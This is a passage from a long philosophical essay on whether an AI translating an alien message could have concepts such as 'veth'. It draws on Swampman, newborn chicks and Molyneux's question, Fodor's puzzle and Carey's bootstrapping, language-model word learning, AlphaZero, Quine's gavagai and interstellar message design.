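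The views agree about the untrained network. Engineers chose its general design because similar networks had learned well, so the design has a purpose. But the network's weights are random, and nothing has yet made any of its internal states useful.

For the trained network, the question is whether training is the right sort of history. Goldstein and Levinstein describe training as a form of artificial selection that gives the weights functions, but they point out that mutations are random, whereas the training algorithm calculates which change would reduce the penalty and makes it. There is also usually only one network, so there is no population of competitors to select from. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that training may not be selection, but note that on Shea's account learning may be enough. That seems reasonable, since the weights still have their current values because of what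 earlier versions of them achieved.

What they achieved in pretraining was better prediction of text, which is why some philosophers look to post-training for functions directed at the world.

On theories that count training, a trained network's states can have content even though it has done nothing since it was switched on. A newborn's lungs likewise have the function of breathing before the first breath, because of what lungs did for earlier generations. The machine that reads the alien message probably isn't one that trained the model, because operators copy a model's weights onto many machines. But a copied file resembles the original because someone copied it, whereas Swampman resembled Davidson by coincidence. On these theories, copying the weights therefore copies the content, much as copying genes passes on the functions of organs. Conceptual role theorists reach the same result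 more simply, because the copy has the same organisation.

Davidson's view is harder to apply. If each individual has to do its own learning, almost no copy of a model in use has thoughts. Davidson also believed that thought requires two creatures who respond to each other and to the same things around them. Even the original model might not qualify, because reading about houses isn't much like looking at one with somebody who calls it a house.

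The network produced by chance is the true counterpart of Swampman. If a model has a hundred billion weights, each stored as 16 binary digits, the chance of producing exactly those weights by tossing coins is about one in 10 to the power of 480 billion. Suppose it happens anyway, and a technician loses track of which drive holds which network. The two networks translate the alien message equally well. According to theories that require a history, only one of the translations is about aliens, and no test could reveal which.

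Davidson compared thoughts to sunburn. A burn from a lamp can match a sunburn cell for cell, but it isn't a sunburn, because the sun didn't cause it. So it isn't absurd that two identical things should differ because of their histories. But both burns hurt equally and need the same treatment, and the AI's missing history likewise doesn't seem to matter to whether its translation is any good. Selection could also undermine the example. If engineers generated billions of random files and kept the only one that worked, its states might have functions on some theories.

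None of these histories includes vething. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) raises a similar difficulty about people, who can think about iPads although iPads played no part in human evolution. Millikan's notion of derived functions offers an answer. Octopuses evolved a mechanism for matching their skin to their surroundings. When an octopus settles on a seabed unlike any its ancestors met, its new skin pattern still has the function of hiding it there. A state the AI forms for "veth" might get its function from training in the same way, but this leaves open whether the function is to track vething or only the use of the word.

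### What newborn animals know

Real newborns, unlike Swampman, are products of evolution. Nativists in philosophy and psychology think that evolution equips animals with some knowledge of particular subjects, such as objects, space and number. Elizabeth Spelke, for example, argues that babies are born with systems for representing and tracking objects. Empiricists think that animals learn these things from experience. Both sides accept that genes prepare animals to learn, as Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) note in *Computational origins of shape perception*, but disagree about whether that preparation is specific to subjects such as objects or shape.

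Babies are hard to use as evidence because researchers rarely test them before they have had some experience. In 1979 Andrew Meltzoff and Richard Borton reported that babies about a month old could recognise by sight the shape of a dummy that they had only felt in their mouths. Other researchers had trouble repeating the result. Even if it is right, babies that age have already had time to look at many things while touching them.

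Chicks can hatch in total darkness without harm and walk on their first day, which makes a cleaner experiment possible. Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024), in *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, hatched chicks in dark boxes containing either smooth wooden cubes or cubes with metal bolts sticking out. Chicks imprint on whatever they first encounter, meaning they become attached to it and tend to approach it. After at least 24 hours, the researchers moved each chick to a lit arena, where it could see for the first time, with one cube of each kind behind mesh.

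When chicks were near either cube during the next six minutes, those raised with smooth cubes spent 61% of that time by the smooth one, and those raised with bumpy cubes spent 45%. The groups already differed in the first minute, so the chicks seem to have recognised by sight something they had known only by touch. But the effect was modest. The researchers excluded 31 of the 103 chicks for never approaching either cube, and the bumpy group's preference was close to an even split. Telling smooth from bumpy may also be easier than telling one shape from another.

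Other experiments have tested how much chicks learn from seeing one object. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes work in which Justin Wood of Indiana University raised 35 chicks individually in chambers where the only object was an image on a screen. For a week, the object turned back and forth through 60 degrees. The chicks then recognised it from 11 new ranges of viewpoints, even where the new view differed more, pixel by pixel, from what they had seen than a different object did.

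The chicks' success seems to be evidence for innate knowledge, since a week with one object seems to give them little to learn from, but it also depends on what they see. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised virtual objects with surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects.

### Molyneux's question

The chick experiment with the cubes tested a version of a question that the Irish politician William Molyneux sent to John Locke in 1688. Suppose a man born blind has learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If he gains his sight and sees both on a table, can he tell which is which before touching them? Locke thought not. *Multimodal Theories of Recognition and Their Relation to Molyneux's Question* (Schwenkler, 2015) supports a more careful division than "no" for empiricists and "yes" for nativists. Someone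 could have an innate concept of a cube and still fail, unless sight and touch also present shapes in a common form or the brain automatically translates between the two senses.

In 2011 Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues published a test of the question. They worked in India with five children aged 8 to 17 who had been blind from birth, four with cataracts and one with clouded corneas. Before surgery the children could see little more than the difference between light and dark. Within two days of the operation on their first eye, they took a matching test with 20 pairs of large, simple shapes from a children's building set. In each trial a child felt or saw one shape and then picked it out from two.

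The children averaged 98% when they felt both the sample and the choices, and 92% when they saw both. When they felt the sample and had to pick it out by sight, they averaged 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers retested three of them later with new shapes. One had improved sharply after five days, without training, and the other two had also improved.

So it seems that Molyneux's man would fail at first but soon learn. One objection is that the children may not have seen the shapes properly. *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux’s Question Empirically* reports Schwenkler's argument that they could have matched one sight to another by counting lines, without seeing a solid shape to compare with what they had felt. Success would also be hard to interpret. According to *Investigating what felt shapes look like*, a newly sighted person might work out the answer instead of recognising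 the shape. With a cube and a sphere, for instance, noticing that one has corners would be enough.

Maimon, Netzer and colleagues tested two boys in Ethiopia, reportedly blind from birth, four and five days after cataract surgery (*Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, 2023). Each matched felt shapes to seen ones in 9 of 10 trials, which someone guessing would do only about 1% of the time. This fits the fast learning in India. But a third boy, who had been blind in only one eye, got 6 of 10, although he had had years to learn what felt shapes look like. Ten trials per child are too few to support firm conclusions.

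Not every link between the senses appears so quickly. Most people match the made-up word "bouba" with a rounded shape and "kiki" with a spiky one. *Visual experience shapes the Bouba-Kiki effect and the size-weight illusion* found no such effect in the first few months after people born blind gained their sight.

A chatbot can explain all of this and say how many edges a cube has. But if somebody connected it to a camera for the first time without further training, it would be worse off than Molyneux's blind man, because he had held a cube.

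### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed that engineers program a child's mind and then educate it, rather than program an adult's. He hoped this would be easy because a child's brain might be like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Engineers would build one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution but expected it to be faster, since an engineer who found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change that would fix it. Modern training also makes directed changes, but it makes them automatically, to the connections within a single network.

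Turing's hope about the notebook is now partly testable. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a fairly generic network on 61 hours of recordings from a camera on one child's head when he was between 6 and 25 months old. If he was awake for 12 hours a day, that is less than 1% of his waking life in that period. According to Scientific American, one part of the network turned images into positions in a mathematical space, and another part turned words into positions in the same space. Training moved a picture and a phrase closer together if they had occurred at the same time.

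The network learned to match many of the child's words to the right things, even in some new pictures. But Mao, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, reports that it had trouble naming objects in unfamiliar scenes. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) repeated the experiment with over 500 hours of video from three children. Networks of several designs learned words from each child's recordings, although what they learned differed from child to child.

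These results suggest that a first word can be learned without inborn knowledge of what words are likely to mean. They don't show that children learn this way. The network was given the speech as written words, whereas a baby has to find the words in a stream of sound. Its pictures also came from a child who had already chosen where to look.

Wood's laboratory ran a similar comparison with chicks. For the 2024 study, Pandey and colleagues built a virtual copy of the chambers and moved a simulated animal around inside it, recording 10,000 images from its viewpoint for each condition in which the chicks were raised. Networks trained on these images learned to recognise the object from new angles. Those that treated images close together in time as views of the same thing also succeeded and failed in ways similar to the chicks. But to test the networks, the researchers trained a simple classifier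 on some of the test images, and the chicks had no such training.

Some of those networks also had assumptions about space built into their design. In the 2025 study, Pandey and colleagues used only networks without such assumptions and measured directly which objects the networks treated as similar. Before training, the networks grouped objects by colour. After training on 80,000 images from a world with one rotating object, they grouped new objects by shape. When the researchers restricted where the simulated animal could look or move, the networks did not learn to group new objects by shape, so they needed many views more than many objects.

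This weakens the argument that chicks must be born able to perceive shape because seeing one object couldn't have been enough to learn it. Chicks might still be born with this ability, since an ability can be both learnable and innate. The networks also don't explain how Versace's chicks recognised something by sight when they had never seen anything before.

### Is a newly built AI a newborn?

A newborn chick has an inherited brain and has learned almost nothing. A newly built language model has already been extensively trained, starting from random numbers. If its trained weights count as what it was born with, it was born knowing French and the rules of chess, but if they count as what it has learned, it was born knowing nothing. Biologists can separate what a chick inherits from what it learns by controlling what it sees after hatching, but in the model the same weights could count as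 either.

"Newborn" does fit the AI's lack of a personal past. If the AI says the alien message reminds it of a winter it once lived through, it is in the same position as Swampman when he seems to remember Davidson's wedding. The AI's training text includes many people's memories of winters, but none of them is its own. A statement about winter in Norway doesn't have this problem, because its truth depends on the weather there, not on the speaker's life.

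The AI begins to acquire a history as it reads. By the hundredth sentence of the message, it has guessed what "veth" means and revised the guess several times. But in most current systems the weights stay fixed during a conversation, so the only record of these guesses is the text so far and the activations computed from it. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reports a suggestion by Coelho Mollo and Millière that examples in a prompt may give a model functions directed at the world while it is running. If they are right, a single conversation might be enough of a history for the AI to have thoughts about vething. It would not be enough on a theory that requires lasting changes from learning, because the AI would start the next conversation without anything it had learned about vething.

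## How can a learner acquire a concept it lacks?

The AI has built every guess about "veth" from concepts it already had, such as storing food or mating. If vething is unlike anything humans have a word for, none of those concepts will fit, and the AI has no obvious source for a better guess. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no learner, human or machine, can learn a concept it doesn't already have.

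### Fodor's puzzle

Fodor published the argument in 1975. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. All learning consists of forming hypotheses and confirming them.
2. A learner can therefore get a new concept only by confirming a hypothesis that combines concepts it already has.
3. The concepts behind most simple words can't be broken down into other concepts.
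4. So nobody can learn those concepts.

Suppose a child guesses that "dog" means an animal that barks and wags its tail. The guess is wrong, because a silent dog with no tail is still a dog. The correct hypothesis is that "dog" applies to dogs, but only someone who already has the concept of a dog can form that hypothesis. This argument implies that nearly all the concepts behind the Oxford English Dictionary's 500,000 or so simple words (those without meaningful parts, like "dog" but not "doghouse") are innate, which is why Carey calls the conclusion "Mad Dog Nativism".

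Fodor later decided that he didn't need the third premise. In a symposium transcribed in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005), he made the new argument with the word "bachelor", which does have a definition. To test the hypothesis that bachelors are unmarried men, a child has to think about unmarried men. But Fodor held that anyone who can do that already has the concept of a bachelor, so the child learns only a word for it. He added that an unlearned concept needn't be innate, because a mind might acquire it through experience without learning it, as a chick becomes attached to an object by imprinting.

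### Which premise is wrong?

Carey, a psychologist, rejects the first two premises. One of her examples is the indigo bunting, a bird that steers by the stars when it migrates. It can't have inherited the knowledge that Polaris marks north, because the Earth's axis slowly shifts and the star that marks north changes. A nestling watches the night sky, finds the point it turns around, and stores the pattern of stars there. In planetarium experiments, researchers made the sky turn around a different point, and the birds later treated that point as north. The nestling forms its representation of north without choosing among hypotheses or combining other representations.

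What the bunting acquires depends on the sky it sees, and a bunting that sees a different sky takes a different direction to be north. Fodor could say that this is acquisition without learning, like imprinting, but then his first premise is true only because he has restricted the word "learning".

According to Carey, people have a similar shortcut for concepts. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time can immediately form the concept "animal of the same kind as that one" without a definition. She can keep that concept even if she later learns that most of what she first noticed is unusual for kangaroos. The shortcut works because she already expects animals to come in kinds whose members share some hidden cause of their looks and behaviour.

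The psychologist Jean Mandler told the same symposium that newborns can't be testing hypotheses, since they have no concepts to state them in. She thinks they start with a few innate ways of describing movement and space, and use these to redescribe what they see in simpler terms. A baby's first concept of an animal might be of a thing that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and responds to other things from a distance. Mandler therefore rejects the first premise. She also rejects the third, at least for babies' concepts, because she thinks these break down into simpler parts.

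Fodor's defenders have a good point about learning by testing hypotheses. *fodor on concepts* (2013), a post on a linguistics blog, states that there is "no induction without a hypothesis space". A learner that weighs hypotheses against evidence must already have a way to state them, and the weighing can't supply it.

Even here, the argument may have a gap. Deigan (2021), in *Don’t Trust Fodor’s Guide in Monte Carlo*, calls the argument Fodor's Circle, because learning a concept by testing hypotheses would require already having it. The published version, *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (2023), proposes luck as a way out. Someone who spins the dials of a combination lock at random may open it without having had the ability to do so. Many cognitive scientists think that minds generate hypotheses partly by random sampling. If so, a child could think of unmarried men by luck, before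 she had the settled ability that counts as having the concept, and then keep the idea because it fits the evidence. This counters the argument about bachelors, but it is less clear how randomly recombining old concepts could produce one that isn't made of them.

The philosopher Georges Rey defends Fodor by distinguishing the concepts a mind possesses from those it can use now. He counts a concept as possessed if the mind could come to use it, so learning only makes usable what the mind already possessed. Carey replies that on this definition everyone possesses every concept they will ever have, which nobody denies. A new laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but it doesn't already contain all those programs. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) also criticizes Fodor's treatment of concept possession, along with his assumptions about expressive power and the structure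 of concepts. It concludes that people do, in an important sense, learn new concepts.

### How children learn what "seven" means

The person who saw the kangaroo already had a place in her thinking for a new kind of animal. Carey thinks people acquire concepts that have no such place by a slower process called bootstrapping. Her main example is counting, which she describes in most detail in her 2014 article and in a summary of her book, *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011).

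Babies can keep track of up to three objects at once. If they watch someone put crackers into two buckets, they will crawl to the one with more, as long as the numbers are small. They can also compare larger groups approximately. But neither ability lets them represent exactly seven or tell 10 from 11.

Soon after their second birthday, American middle-class children can recite "one, two, three, four" while pointing to objects. At first the words are placeholders in a fixed order, with no more meaning than "a, b, c, d". Then the child learns that "one" applies to a single thing, but takes all the other number words to mean something like "some". Seven to nine months later she works out "two", and after that "three" and "four". Carey suggests that the child stores a mental model of a small set for each word, and calls a group "two" if its members pair off with the two items in that word's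 model.

By now the child knows "three" in two separate ways, as a place in a list and as a word for groups like this one. When she counts three toys, she stops at the very word she would have used for them anyway. The coincidence prompts her to line up the two orders. Moving one word along the list goes with adding one toy to the group. From the few cases she knows, she concludes that this holds for the rest of her list:

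if a number word stands for n, the next word stands for n + 1

The child can now work out "seven", although she never had a stored model of seven things. She reaches this point at about age three and a half or four. Her counting list may still stop at ten, and she will conclude only later that there is no highest number.

The obvious objection is that the child couldn't draw this conclusion unless she already had the idea of "one more". Rey adds a problem that the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised about all induction. Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before the year 2100, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so we can't tell from the evidence alone which to expect of the rest. Similarly, the child's evidence about the first four words fits both the rule that each word means one more than the last and the rule that every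 word after "four" means "lots", so something in her must already favour the right rule.

Carey agrees that the learner must already have something, but thinks it isn't the concept. When a baby sees another toy appear, her memory adds an item to its model of the scene. This process distinguishes two toys from three without containing any symbol for "one more". Bootstrapping gives the child a symbol for what had only been part of how her memory worked. On Goodman's problem, Carey says psychologists have to find out which constraints make people prefer some conclusions to others, but don't have to justify induction.

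Steven Piantadosi and colleagues showed in 2012 that a computer could reach the same result on Fodor's terms. They gave it concepts for sets of one, two, three and four, the order of the number words, and a powerful set of logical operations. After evaluating more than 11,000 hypotheses built from these, it learned to count up to ten, passing through stages like a child's. Carey objects that there is no evidence that toddlers have all those logical operations. But she accepts that if they do, she would have to give up her claim that learning to count lets them express something they couldn't express before. Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination*, doubts that children get whole numbers by Carey's route.

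Carey's case that children use bootstrapping is stronger than her case that the result is wholly new. Her stages fit what children do, and a child who fails one test of a number word usually fails the others. But the result is wholly new only if children didn't already have the concept "one more", and that depends on whether a rule that a mind follows but can't yet think about counts as a concept.

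### Four ways to explain "veth"

Suppose two adults veth when they merge their memories into one offspring. Nobody on Earth knows this, but another passage in the message might convey it to the AI in any of four ways.

The passage could give the definition. The AI would then know that vething takes two, that it produces one new individual, and that the guess about storing food was wrong. English can describe vething even though it had no word for it. On Fodor's revised argument, the AI has learned no new concept, because anything that could understand the definition could already think about vething. The definition also leaves out a good deal, such as whether the parents keep their memories and whether the offspring of parents who remember the same quarrel differently might remember it both ways.

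A definition can't convey a concept exactly if its words don't. Carey describes children who insist that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. Their concept combines what adults separate into weight and density, so no adult word translates it. An adult can still learn it from a rough gloss, such as "degree of heaviness", and long study of the children's answers. If the makers of the artifact didn't separate memories from habits or parts of the body, for example, "merge their memories" would also be a rough gloss, and the AI could mistake it for an exact translation.

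An analogy might compare vething to human conception, with memories in place of genes. This conveys a whole pattern at once, in which two parents each contribute to one new individual. But the AI has to decide how far the pattern extends. Human parents lose nothing at conception and each pass on half their genes, so the AI might infer that vething parents keep all their memories and that the offspring gets half of each parent's. If the message had compared vething to the merger of two companies, the AI would be more likely to infer that the parents cease to exist.

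The message might also include examples of the word in use, such as a sentence about a young one who knew the way to two homes it had never visited, because the adults who vethed it had lived there. From a few sentences like this, the AI could learn a lot about what usually happens, including things a definition leaves out, such as whether the offspring grieves for its parents' dead friends. But they wouldn't settle the word's boundaries, such as whether two adults who taught a child everything they remembered would count as vething. The AI also has no case in front of it, so it can't take the word to mean "the same kind of thing as that", as the kangaroo's observer did.

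If the message explains nothing, the AI can keep "veth" as a placeholder. It can use the word to mean whatever its speakers mean, record that adults do it before the long cold, and wait to learn more. Kepler did something like this when he coined *vis motrix* for whatever came from the sun and moved the planets. He filled in the idea over the years by comparing it with light and magnetism. Newton's gravity descends from it, but gravity explains why planets leave a straight path, not why they keep moving. A placeholder thus lets a learner think about something before understanding it, and later revise nearly everything it believed about it. But the placeholder may stay empty. The AI could use "veth" correctly in a hundred sentences and still not know that it involves memories.

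### How language models learn new words

Of these four ways, researchers have tested learning from examples most directly on language models. In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models to get better at learning words from examples. For each exercise, they took five sentences containing the same uncommon word, such as "ski", and replaced the word with a marker. The model had to predict each sentence from the ones before it. The same marker stood for a different word in every exercise, so the model couldn't memorise its meaning and had to work it out each time.

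Wang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on about as much speech to children as a child hears in a year. In the test, a model saw four sentences for each of four words it hadn't seen before, then had to match another sentence to the right word. It chose correctly 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Llama-3 8B, a 2024 model trained on vastly more text, scored 71%. So a model can learn how to pick up new words without training on trillions of words.

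A model could match sentences by topic alone, since a sentence about snow is likely to go with other sentences about snow, whatever the missing word is. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested grammar with sentences on unrelated topics. Given one example each of a new noun and a new verb, Llama-3 matched a new sentence to the right word 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the special training, it did so 83% of the time. That training changed only the vectors for the marker and for a second token that separated the sentences, so most of the ability must already have been in the model.

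The trained models often wrote definitions that were close but incomplete. One model read that a collector had inspected an antique watch and disappointed the seller by calling it a "swiz". It defined the word as something "not genuine or authentic" and missed that a swiz is meant to deceive. An AI that read one sentence about vething might similarly learn that it involves reproduction but miss that it involves memories.

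"Swiz" is also an existing word that Llama-3 may have seen in its original training. A fairer comparison with "veth" comes from 33 invented words for blends of two familiar things, such as a cello and a bagpipe. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare new sentences that models with and without the special training wrote using these words. The base version of Llama-3 with the special training won 55% of comparisons and lost 42% to the same version without it. The version already trained to follow instructions did worse with the special training, winning 36% and losing 52%. These are small models by current standards, and GPT-4o's preferences don't measure understanding. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk that has not been peer reviewed, suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural mind. If so, a test that shows a child has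 a concept may be weaker evidence that a model has it.

In all these tests, the model learned the new word without any change to its weights. Wang and colleagues had changed the weights beforehand to improve the model's general ability, but it would still lose what it had learned about "swiz" when a new conversation began. Developers could instead give "veth" its own token and adjust that token's vector until it fitted the message, as researchers have done with other rare words. They could also train the whole network on the message. Either way, the AI would have the word in every later conversation, along with any mistake it had made about it.

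This difference also affects how Fodor's puzzle applies. While the weights are fixed, the AI can reach only the internal states that those weights allow. Rey might say that the AI therefore had the concept of vething from the start. Carey could answer that a bunting's brain allows for countless norths without containing any of them. Training that changes the weights can also change which states the network can reach, so it is more likely to involve the kind of learning that Fodor thought impossible.

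### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

People can also learn concepts from a machine. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

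Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones that it had considered. They looked for a list of numbers v such that, at each step t,

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

where z⁺ₜ holds the network's activations in the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ those in a worse one. Many lists meet this condition, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, ignoring signs, which tends to make most of them zero. They treated the result as a candidate for a concept behind AlphaZero's plan.

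To find candidate concepts worth teaching, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games didn't account for them better than human games did.

The grandmasters, who included former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, first tried to find the best move in a set of positions. Then they studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or a definition for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

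| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one position, a grandmaster immediately put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, to tempt Black into attacking it with a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's position, and in one continuation AlphaZero could exploit this four moves later by sacrificing its queen. The grandmaster solved none of the four positions for this concept before studying AlphaZero's play, and two of four new ones afterwards. With another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before studying its play but missed it afterwards.

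All four players improved, but the numbers are small. Each saw four positions per concept at each stage, for three or four concepts, so the gains were about five, three, two and one correct answers. The final positions may have been easier than the first ones, and there was no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. But the scores may also understate what the players had learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

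It is also uncertain how new the concepts were. Schut and colleagues write that AlphaZero often combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, and they found that the bishop concept was closely linked to the ordinary idea of gaining space. Fodor could say that the grandmasters already had the ideas that were combined. Even so, they seem to have learned from examples something that neither they nor the researchers had put into words.

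If the AI formed a concept of vething from the raw signal, researchers might try to teach the concept to people in the same way, by collecting the passages where the AI's internal state for vething was strongest. But the grandmasters knew the rules of chess and could follow AlphaZero's moves until they saw why the plan worked. A person looking at a hundred passages of alien pulses would know only that the AI had grouped them together.

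## Can a message be deciphered without a shared language?

Field linguists have learned languages without a dictionary or an interpreter, so a learner doesn't need to share a language with the speakers beforehand. But those linguists had the speakers in front of them, while an AI with the raw alien signal has only the pulses. Some philosophers have concluded that even with the speakers' help, much of the meaning would remain unsettled.

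### A rabbit runs past

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. He called her task radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a man says "Gavagai", and she writes down "rabbit" as a first guess.

She can't test the guess just by listening. Suppose the language has one-word sentences that mean "animal", "white" and "rabbit". If the man volunteers only one at a time, she won't learn by listening that he would also call every rabbit an animal. She has to ask "Gavagai?" in many different situations and note whether he agrees.

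To do that, she must recognise agreement, and a nod may not mean yes. If he always answers "evet" or "yok", she can repeat his own remarks back to him. The word he usually answers with is probably "yes". She can also answer his remarks with each word in turn and see which one leaves him calmer.

Once the linguist can recognize the speaker's words for "yes" and "no", she can find out which situations prompt him to accept or reject "Gavagai". Quine called this the sentence's stimulus meaning. If he accepts "Gavagai" in just the situations where she would accept "Rabbit", the two sentences match as closely as this evidence can show.

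The match still doesn't settle what "gavagai" refers to, because wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Quine's reason why the linguist can't settle it by pointing to the ear, then to the foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. To ask that, she must already have translated "is the same as", and the speaker's expression might instead mean "is part of the same rabbit as". His "yes" would then be consistent with "gavagai" meaning a rabbit part. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to improve on this kind of test, but Quine's defenders reply that a translator can always keep a strange translation of one word by adopting strange translations of others.

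Quine thought there was no fact for the linguist to discover about which translation was right. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never singles out one theory in physics either, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation is less settled than physics, because the rival translations all still fit even after we have chosen a theory of the whole physical world, including everything people are disposed to say.

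That reply works only if behaviour in observable circumstances is all there is to meaning. Dolan (1967) argued that Quine's conclusion doesn't follow from his criteria for a good translation, because they leave out much of the relevant evidence. Searle and others pointed out that Quine's argument also applies to your own words. If he is right, there is no fact about whether you mean rabbits or rabbit parts, which is very hard to believe. That may be a good reason to reject his view of meaning, but it gives the linguist no new evidence about what the man means.

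In practice she will choose "rabbit", and Quine did not object to that. *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge* quotes his explanation that she takes the speaker to be "enough like us to have a brief general term for rabbits" and none for their stages or parts. That assumption is sensible for another human being but much less so for the makers of the artifact. If they merge in pairs, they might well have a short word for the stretch of life between two mergers and no word for a whole individual.

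### What the speaker believes

Donald Davidson, who invented Swampman, worked on a related problem that he called radical interpretation. His interpreter wants a theory that gives, for each sentence of the language, the condition under which it is true:

"Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining.

An interpreter's evidence is that a speaker holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby. But what people hold true depends on both what their words mean and what they believe. If someone says "Es regnet" under a clear sky, the words may not mean "It is raining", or he may have mistaken a lawn sprinkler for rain. The interpreter can't work out either his meanings or his beliefs without knowing the other.

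Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is rational and that his beliefs are broadly like hers, then works out what his words must mean. She can still conclude that he is mistaken when that is the most intelligible explanation of what he does.

The principle of charity leaves some choices open. If someone calls emeralds "blue", you can take her to mean green, or to mean blue and be wrong about emeralds. Davidson thought either interpretation would work if you applied it consistently, just as you can measure temperature in Fahrenheit or centigrade. For that reason he didn't follow Quine in denying that there are facts about meaning. The comparison seems too reassuring, though, because switching temperature scales doesn't change whether a report of the temperature is true, while switching interpretations changes whether what she said about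 emeralds is true.

Quine's linguist and Davidson's interpreter can question a speaker and see what the speaker sees. The AI can do neither. It can't ask "Veth?" as two adults go by, and it doesn't know whether it was raining when the makers composed their sentence about rain. It could charitably assume that they were usually right about their own world, but this helps only if it already knows something about that world. Most designers of interstellar messages have therefore started with subjects they expect to be the same everywhere.

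### Messages that teach their own language

In 1960 the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published a design for a language called Lincos, short for *lingua cosmica*, which a sender would teach by radio from scratch. It starts with arithmetic. In simplified form, an early lesson might look like this, where each dot is a pulse and ★ and ◆ are two distinctive signals:

●● ★ ●● ◆ ●●●●

●● ★ ●●● ◆ ●●●●●

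●●●● ★ ● ◆ ●●●●●

After the first line, ★ could mean "plus" or "times", since 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4. The second line rules out "times", which would have given six pulses. The third line also fits "plus", as would a hundred more. A receiver who notices this has learned words for addition and equality without a dictionary, because the pulses are examples of the numbers they stand for.

Quine could still object that every line would also be true if ◆ meant "is no more than". The receiver rejects this reading because a sender who meant it would surely have included a line such as 2 ★ 2 ◆ 7. So even the first lesson relies on some charity, because the receiver must assume that the sender intends the examples to be true and typical.

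After arithmetic, Freudenthal moved on to time, behaviour and motion. To teach words for behaviour, he wrote conversations in which one character sets another a problem, hears the answer and comments on it. A receiver who can solve the problem can see which comment follows correct answers, but that comment might mean "good" or just "true". To distinguish the two meanings, a sender needs to include true answers that are bad, such as "2 + 3" in reply to "What is 2 + 3?"

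Pictures are an alternative to a constructed language. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send 1,679 binary digits into space. That number is 23 × 73, and because both factors are prime, the digits can fill a rectangle with more than one row and column in only two ways. They form a jumble in 23 rows of 73, but in 73 rows of 23 they form a picture that includes a human figure, a DNA molecule and the telescope.

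The factors reveal the picture's shape but not what it depicts. *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (Zenil, Adams and colleagues, 2023) notes that the drawings depend almost entirely on human visual conventions. Even humans have struggled. In 1962 the astronomer Frank Drake sent an early version to nine colleagues who had attended a conference on extraterrestrial life with him. *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (Heller, 2017) reports that he received one answer, another string of digits that formed a picture of an olive in a martini glass. Its sender had clearly grasped that the message was a picture, but it took about a year before an electronics engineer, who had seen the message in a magazine for amateur codebreakers, deciphered the contents.

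### Would aliens have our arithmetic?

All this assumes that the receiver already has the idea of addition and only has to connect ★ to it. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Marvin Minsky (1985), one of the founders of AI research, argued that any intelligent species would have the idea, because of what he called sparseness. For some ideas, anything that does roughly the same job is either exactly the same idea or enormously more complicated, so a mind that tries simple ideas first will find the simple one.

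His evidence came from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They set out to examine every possible computer program in order of size, using the simple machines that Alan Turing had described in 1936. They got through a few thousand. Some of the machines stopped, many erased their input, and most repeated the same steps for ever. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by making a string of symbols one longer again and again.

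Minsky also invites the reader to try inventing a slightly different arithmetic, one without the number 4. If you make 2 + 2 equal 5, then 5 is an even number, and so are 7 and 9. As you keep fixing the inconsistencies, you end up with the old numbers under new names. If you instead make two different numbers equal, you get a system that mathematicians can use but that can't keep track of real things.

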